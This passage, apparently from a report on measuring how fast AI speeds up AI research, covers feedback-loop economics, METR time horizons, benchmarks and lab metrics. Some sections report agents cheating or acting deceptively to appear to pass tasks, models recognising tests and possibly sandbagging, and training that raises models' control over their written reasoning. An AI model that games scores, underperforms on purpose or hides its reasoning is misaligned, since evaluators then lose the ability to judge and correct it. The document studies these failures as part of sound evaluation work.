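Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related condition using quantities that economists have more practice in estimating. They asked when AI capabilities would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, that happens when this product exceeds 1:

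return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple every year, so the value used is 1. In most industries, keeping up the same rate of improvement takes ever more research effort.

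Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute score roughly 6.5 points higher, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would need to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

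They then compared this with what has happened so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Since then, Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point over 16 points, which makes the whole product slightly less than 0.6. The true figure may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

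But 9% is an average, and the return may have been rising. If productivity had reached only 1.3 times its old level after the first eight points and then climbed to 4 times over the last eight, the recent return would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the return is increasing and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. In November, forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the uplift from each additional point must recently have been growing. So the September calculation is some evidence that the loop had not become self-sustaining over the previous year and a half, but weak evidence about the present.

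The loop can also run through money, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make better models. In a fuller version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine these routes in a matrix, much as Burtsev does with laboratories. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic, which grows faster than the others, making up a larger share of the total, so it isn't clear that the loop itself has strengthened.

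### How much help does a doubling take?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many people to ask what a doubled pace of progress implies about how much AI helps researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubling to estimate the labour uplift, which is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it.

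Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The derivation assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply the entire acceleration. To double the overall growth rate, they must improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. This range is consistent with training compute having supplied between a third and a half of past growth. If it supplied a third, algorithms supplied two thirds and must now supply five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much. Since the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times.

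Researchers need labour to come up with improvements and compute to test them. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas production function in which the two matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √labour × √experiment compute

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling algorithmic progress takes about four times as much labour, and tripling it takes about nine times as much.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A faster laboratory uses up the easy ideas sooner, while its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this doesn't prove much, because people are not very good at judging their own productivity and each step in the derivation could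 be off by a lot.

A tenfold uplift in this sense is much greater than the gain from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests counting AI as a fourfold uplift if the company would be equally happy to give up the AI and have all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.

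Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and would speed up overall progress by less. The two readings of Anthropic's version 3.0 threshold therefore differed greatly.

### Do experiments limit the loop?

The most doubtful step is the one that combines labour with experiment compute. To find out whether an idea works, researchers usually have to train a trial model, which takes chips and time. The research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so adding a lot of clever AI labour would not speed up research enormously.

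Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is 1, as Cotra assumes, extra labour always helps, though less and less, while below 1 the total gain from extra labour is limited. Epoch AI, quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, knew of no good estimate for AI research but pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. With that value and equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour would speed up algorithmic progress at most about fivefold.

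Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), went further and assumed, partly for simplicity, that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. At the more optimistic end, Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. The table shows how much these choices change the uplift needed, with experiment compute fixed and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

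| Assumption | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 0.55, compute 0.45 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Equal weights, elasticity 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |
| Compute only (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The Forethought post that quotes Epoch AI argues that labour and compute are probably better substitutes in AI research than in other fields. That seems plausible, since a good researcher can learn more from a small experiment, or drop a bad idea before using any chips to test it. History also fits poorly with a low elasticity of substitution. Laboratories have far more chips than they had a few years ago. If chips and labour were poor substitutes, and chips were not in severe shortage then, labour should now be the scarce input and AI labour extremely valuable.

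Still, nobody has settled the question with data. Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an explosion requires compute and labour to be good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues describe their attempt to estimate this substitutability as inconclusive. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but this finding doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

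Anthropic's supply of compute is still growing, which weakens another of Cotra's assumptions. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Counting it also lowers the labour uplift that the acceleration implies. With Greenblatt's weights, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress implies an uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 3 if experiment compute is twice what it would have been.

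Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, imagines a laboratory whose compute grows eightfold over two years while its labour uplift reaches 3.5. With Greenblatt's weights, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling. A threshold based only on acceleration due to AI would count just that doubling.

Diminishing returns could also stop the loop, even with plenty of chips. An earlier Forethought report found that AI software probably improves faster than research effort has to grow to sustain that improvement. In the report's model, fully automated research would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1 for the return to research is less favourable, because any weakness elsewhere in the loop would keep the product below the threshold. They also expect AI to run out of improvements in some areas sooner than in others. For example, a program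 that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI that rewrites it.

### What the models leave out

That example shows a weakness in Burtsev's model, which puts research capability on a single scale. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI improves only one of them, gains might compound quickly at first, but total efficiency would only double even if that process became free. R would be above 1 for a while and then drop sharply, so an evaluator who measured it during the early gains could easily misjudge the following year.

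Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ability. A laboratory could therefore amplify its gains in coding and optimisation while its models improved much more slowly at tasks such as running a business or judging which research direction deserves a year's work. A single number would not show this difference, which matters because safeguards against different dangers may depend on different abilities.

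A more immediate problem is that nobody has estimated the main parameters. Burtsev says that existing evidence does not separately identify a, χ or σ, and chose values to produce contrasting scenarios. The half-year delay is a plausible guess. In the example above, raising χ from 0.5 to 0.8 raised R from 0.75 to 1.2, and it would be hard to say which figure is closer to the truth at any real laboratory.

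Speed and self-amplification can also be cleanly separated only in the simplest version of the model. As a laboratory produces more AI-written research, reviewers may become overloaded and experiment queues may grow, lowering χ. More compute could raise χ by clearing the queues. A breakthrough could make new, easy discoveries possible and suddenly lower σ. For now, these complications make R a poor trigger for a legal obligation, though it remains a useful guide to what to measure.

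### Testing a model or testing a laboratory

A test of a model on its own can measure a level of ability. It might also give a rough estimate of *a*, because a model that is better at research should help more. The other quantities depend on factors outside the model. The share of its work that reaches the next model depends on the company's reviewers, software and chips, the delay depends on how often the company trains a successor, and the difficulty of further progress depends on the state of the field. The same weights could therefore be part of an amplifying loop at one company and have very little effect at another.

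In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also think benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking facts about the laboratory, such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital rather than labour, and what permissions AI systems have. They would use several of these measures together because no single one would be reliable. Anthropic has proposed three measurements of the laboratory: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute.

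Those figures would not be enough to estimate R. An evaluator would also need to follow gains through several generations of models and see whether each gain made the next easier to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues would start by asking companies for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending among people, data and chips, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Most of this information is commercially sensitive, and checking whether R was above 1 for the whole industry would require it from several competitors at once.

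A certificate based on such evidence would have to cover the laboratory's working methods as well as its model. If the laboratory later automated its code review or halved the time between training runs, gains could begin to compound even if the model the certifier tested had not changed.

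## Testing a model's research ability on tasks

A model's ability is easier to test than a whole laboratory's, because the evaluator needs only the model and some tasks. The evaluator chooses research or engineering tasks, finds out how long they take skilled people, and sees which ones the model can finish. METR's version of this test measures a model's time horizon, and its chart of time horizons since 2019 is probably the best-known picture of AI progress.

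### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) sets out the method. The researchers began with 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program to convert data files after inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times as fast on graphics chips.

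METR then paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators test a new model. They first try it on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on time and tokens. Afterwards they look for cheating, check that the model didn't run out of tokens, and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

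Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a graded score, so METR sets a pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The researchers then fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β. For example, a model might have a β of 0.86 and a horizon of 12 hours, which is roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

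| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 59% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models they tested. A laboratory that needs reliable work should use the 80% horizon.

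A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

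The people timed on the tasks were also new to the projects. When METR tried the method on real repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour task could therefore take an experienced team member between about half an hour and an hour and a half. This matters for self-improvement thresholds because a model would have to replace researchers who know their own laboratory's code very well.

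### Earlier research benchmarks

The eight-hour research tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that METR published in 2024. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 published papers from scratch. In the original results, the best agents won medals in about 17% of the MLE-bench competitions and earned about 21% of the marks on PaperBench.

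The leading models of that period had time horizons of about an hour or less. Based on the curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass 80% of eight-hour tasks, so RE-Bench can do little to distinguish between the strongest models of late 2026.

### When a model outgrows the test

Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful when every strong model gets nearly full marks. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how this happened to MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Scores can't go much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon fails differently, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Once the model passes nearly all of them, the data give little information about where the curve falls to 50%, and the upper limit of the estimate rises sharply.

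METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. A month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20.

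In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, which is almost eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Someone relying on this result could therefore be wrong by most of a year about when models would pass a fixed limit. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate.

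Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to test on people. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do one. Evaluators can instead estimate how long people would need, or look for long tasks whose results are easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can complete rebuilds that would take people weeks. Such tasks extend the range of measurement, but they give the agent an exact target from the start, which a research project rarely does.

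Estimates of how long people take to complete tasks add further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a threshold set in hours or months, such as the two-month limit that OpenAI's critic proposed, the uncertainty in the horizons matters more than the stability of the doubling time. At recent rates, a factor of 2.3 equals four or five months of progress.

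The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so the chart may exaggerate their progress in those years.

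### METR's November 2026 update

METR revised its tests again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

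Models kept improving on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR had put the doubling time at 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024. The new rate falls between the two, so it doesn't clearly show that progress on these tasks has sped up or slowed down.

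The results were weaker where the work needed judgement. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings are a little hard to reconcile, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models have improved a good deal at designing tests in a year but still don't do it well.

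According to the update's full title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models now succeed at the tasks where timing people is most expensive. Open-ended work is even harder to measure, because people have to agree on what counts as a good result before anyone can plot a trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

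### Passing without doing the work

An automatic score can be wrong if the check behind it is weak. METR's Progress Report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. In January it also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Flagging and review clearly catch some false passes, but the reviewers can't count the ones they miss, and longer runs give them more to read.

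A pass can mislead even when the model hasn't cheated. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the software changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench and that passed the automatic tests. Human graders can catch such problems, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. But human grading brings back much of the cost that automatic marking was meant to avoid.

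### Training on the test

A model trained on a test's answers will score higher than its ability warrants. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists checking the training data for test material among good practices. Usually only the developer can do this, since outsiders rarely see the training data. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only with providers that don't retain the task data.

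Some evidence suggests that leaked answers did not explain the early results. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a small set of repairs to METR's own software that had not been in the training data. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. Evaluators would have to repeat this check for newer models. Replacing a leaked task is expensive when timing one person on the new task costs thousands of dollars.

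A developer can train on thousands of similar tasks even when the test tasks are kept private. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, where a computer can easily check answers. The improvement is real, but it may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

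### Budget and elicitation

Tests can also score a model too low. In January METR changed the software it runs its tests in, and compared the old and new versions on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old software to 6.0 in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software, and for most models the differences were small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

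That is reassuring about the choice between two competent set-ups, but it is weaker evidence about how much a developer could gain from months of work on a scaffold built for one model. The gain may be large, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The token budget matters for the same reason. METR checks that its token limit is generous enough, but a single time horizon can't show how much further a model would get with a hundred times as many tokens. METR's Tom Cunningham has surveyed measures that compare agents as spending rises, which would be more informative here. A laboratory trying to speed up its own research may spend far more on a hard problem than any evaluator would, so it makes sense to treat an evaluator's result as a minimum.

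### Models that recognise a test

In work METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI investigators to examine 19 alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. A model that identifies a test as a capability test could do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

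To detect deliberate underperformance, developers vary the prompts, repeat the runs and compare results across different kinds of test. Inconsistent scores would expose a clumsy attempt, but these checks might miss a model that underperformed consistently. Reading the model's reasoning is probably a better check. METR found that the most advanced models it studied in early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a plan to fail would often be visible. This may change, because in another METR experiment a small amount of extra training raised four models' success at controlling what appeared in their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks.

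Much of the deception METR has observed so far would raise scores, because the agents were trying to look successful. But a model could in principle learn during training to avoid high scores if they led to restrictions, much as Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken tool calls.

### What the tasks leave out

Most of these tasks have a clear goal and a quick way to tell whether the agent has reached it. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. METR's Progress Report found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary than at work where progress is easy to verify.

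Trials on real work show a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones at 80% success. Some of that difference may arise because METR timed contractors, who were much slower than people who knew the code.

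How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, yet it struggles with some simple spatial reasoning. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, because a small step in score may mean a huge gain in real ability or almost none. If Lewis is right, task tests are much better suited to a threshold set at a level of ability than to one like Anthropic's, which requires judging when progress has doubled.

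Tests that leave out choosing what to work on miss a skill that is especially important in AI research. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this skill directly in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

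These results suggest that models' judgement lags well behind their engineering, but the test is too small to measure much else. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The best of several models could fairly easily reach that score by luck, and humans get only about 25 more pairs right than guessing would. More pairs would help, but experts would have to label them, and people match those labels only about three quarters of the time. An evaluator could get a firmer answer by carrying out both proposals in every pair and comparing the results, but that would take as long as the research itself.

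## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A model's score on research tasks indicates how much it could help a laboratory, but not how much it does help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't measure the actual effect, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Companies and outside researchers have run trials with and without AI, surveyed staff, and tracked the share of work that AI does, its success rate on work that people hand over to it, and spending on AI. None of these methods directly measures how much faster research progresses.

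### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers list tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare how long the two groups of tasks take. Without random assignment, people would use AI mostly where they expect it to help, which would bias the comparison.

METR ran the best-known trial of how AI affects developers' speed in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

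That result describes the models of early 2025. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up meaningfully, but it concluded that its method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. If AI makes a developer three times as fast on a quarter of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that excludes that quarter will find no effect.

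Many developers also run several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks run side by side, the developer finishes all three in two hours, but a trial that times each task separately records six. Both problems make the speed-up look smaller than it is.

Chan and colleagues propose trials on AI research tasks that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed teams beat AI alone, people still contribute to the research. If those people mainly check the AI's work, the result also suggests that human oversight improves that work. These trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, whose abilities vary far more from one trial to the next than a model's do.

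### Asking the staff

Surveys cost much less. Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has already asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher's job.

For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI asked respondents a hypothetical question about how much of their team's headcount they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the median respondent would be equally happy with or without that trade, 60 people with agents are as valuable as 100 without them, so access to agents is equivalent to multiplying staff by about 1.7.

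This is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because they have to compare AI with something whose value they know. But the choice was hypothetical, and a team can probably manage for three months without people it would badly need over three years.

Survey answers can also drift when nothing else has changed. People may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop reporting time saved on a chore they no longer think of as their job. In METR's trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Today's models help more, so staff are less likely to get the direction wrong, but they could easily misjudge the size of the effect.

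### The share of work that AI does

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. But AI makes code so easy to produce that people produce a lot of it with little value. For this reason, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, according to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog. The extra code may also get less scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues found that output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen.

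Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure covers research as well as code. Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation scale, which grades work by how people and AI divide it. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was at or above a lower level, "AI collaborates". The measure weights tasks by human working time, so a week-long project counts more than a quick fix.

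If the work Claude led had taken people no time, and AI had made no difference on the rest, they would have needed 74% of their former time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower, because people still spend time supervising, or higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

Some of the ratings behind the 26% come from Claude, so a bias in how it judges its own contribution would affect the result. Replacing the rater with a newer model could also change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

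A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that the share of work led by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose Claude leads 500 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. The share of work it leads goes up, but progress speeds up only if some of those experiments are useful.

A breakdown by type of work is more informative than a single share. Epoch AI's taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used it to sort the text that coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Counting text probably understates planning somewhat, since a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence. Even so, the breakdown suggests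 that people were still making most decisions about direction.

### Success on delegated work

Of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The requirement that nobody steps in greatly affects how many tasks count. In its September report, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well have been the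 more open-ended ones.

The average also hides wide differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers delegated equal amounts of both kinds of work, overall success would be 52%. If they shifted to four fifths checks, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the models.

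OpenAI's task mix changed over the period, and the company acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Its September report had already noted a marked increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, the kind of work they do best. The bias can also go the other way, because if researchers respond to better models by handing over harder tasks, the success rate may stay flat while the models improve a lot.

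Converting a success rate into time saved also requires knowing how long people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, instructions and checking take half an hour, and the person has to redo every failed task from scratch.

| Success rate | Average time with an agent | Speed-up on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
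| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

If instructions and checking took an hour and a half instead, using the agent at a 46% success rate would be slightly slower than doing the work by hand. Even at half an hour, which gives a 1.4-fold speed-up on such tasks, a researcher who spends 30% of the day on them would be only about 10% faster overall. The example is somewhat pessimistic, because a failed attempt may be partly usable and people can do other work while an agent runs.

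### Spending and running time

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In October the figure was $2,400. Before June, agents ran for a total of less than one eight-hour workday for every human workday. That rose to 3.1 by mid-August and 5.7 in October.

Heavy spending on agents suggests that their help is worth having, since a company would eventually stop paying for useless ones. It is weaker evidence of how much the help is worth. Researchers don't pay the bill themselves, and if OpenAI makes a profit on the models it sells, running them costs it less than the list price. Spending could also fall without researchers getting any less help, if a more efficient model did the same work for half the money.

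If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, spending $2,400 a day on AI adds 60% to that cost, but the researcher doesn't necessarily get 60% more done. Total running time doesn't measure output either, because it includes time an agent spends all night on a hopeless approach.

### Fourteen measures at once

The set of measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 has fourteen parts, listed here with one way that each can mislead.

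| Metric | What a company would record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | Models' scores on AI research tasks | Real research is messier |
| 2. Trials | Results for people, AI and mixed teams | Participants' skills vary |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage and cheating in tests | Models may recognise the test |
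| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Doesn't identify the cause |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported use and time saved | People misjudge their own speed |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play it down |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours on each activity, from tracking software | Misses thinking away from the screen |
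| 9. Defects | Faults in AI-produced work, by level of review | Reviewers may be better at finding human errors |
| 10. Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | Misses attempts that stay hidden |
| 11. Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | May rise while people are still the bottleneck |
| 12. Compute use | Computing power for each research activity | A new training method can also shift it |
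| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Rises with any big purchase of chips |
| 14. Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Staff may not use the permission |

Several of these measure oversight rather than speed. Chan and colleagues are concerned about an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in its work became more common, that would be much more alarming than either change alone. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

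Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of any such metric would mean the risk is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such figures, but neither has proposed a value that would trigger a limit. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that none of the published figures shows whether staff understand the work they approve.

### More output without faster progress

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

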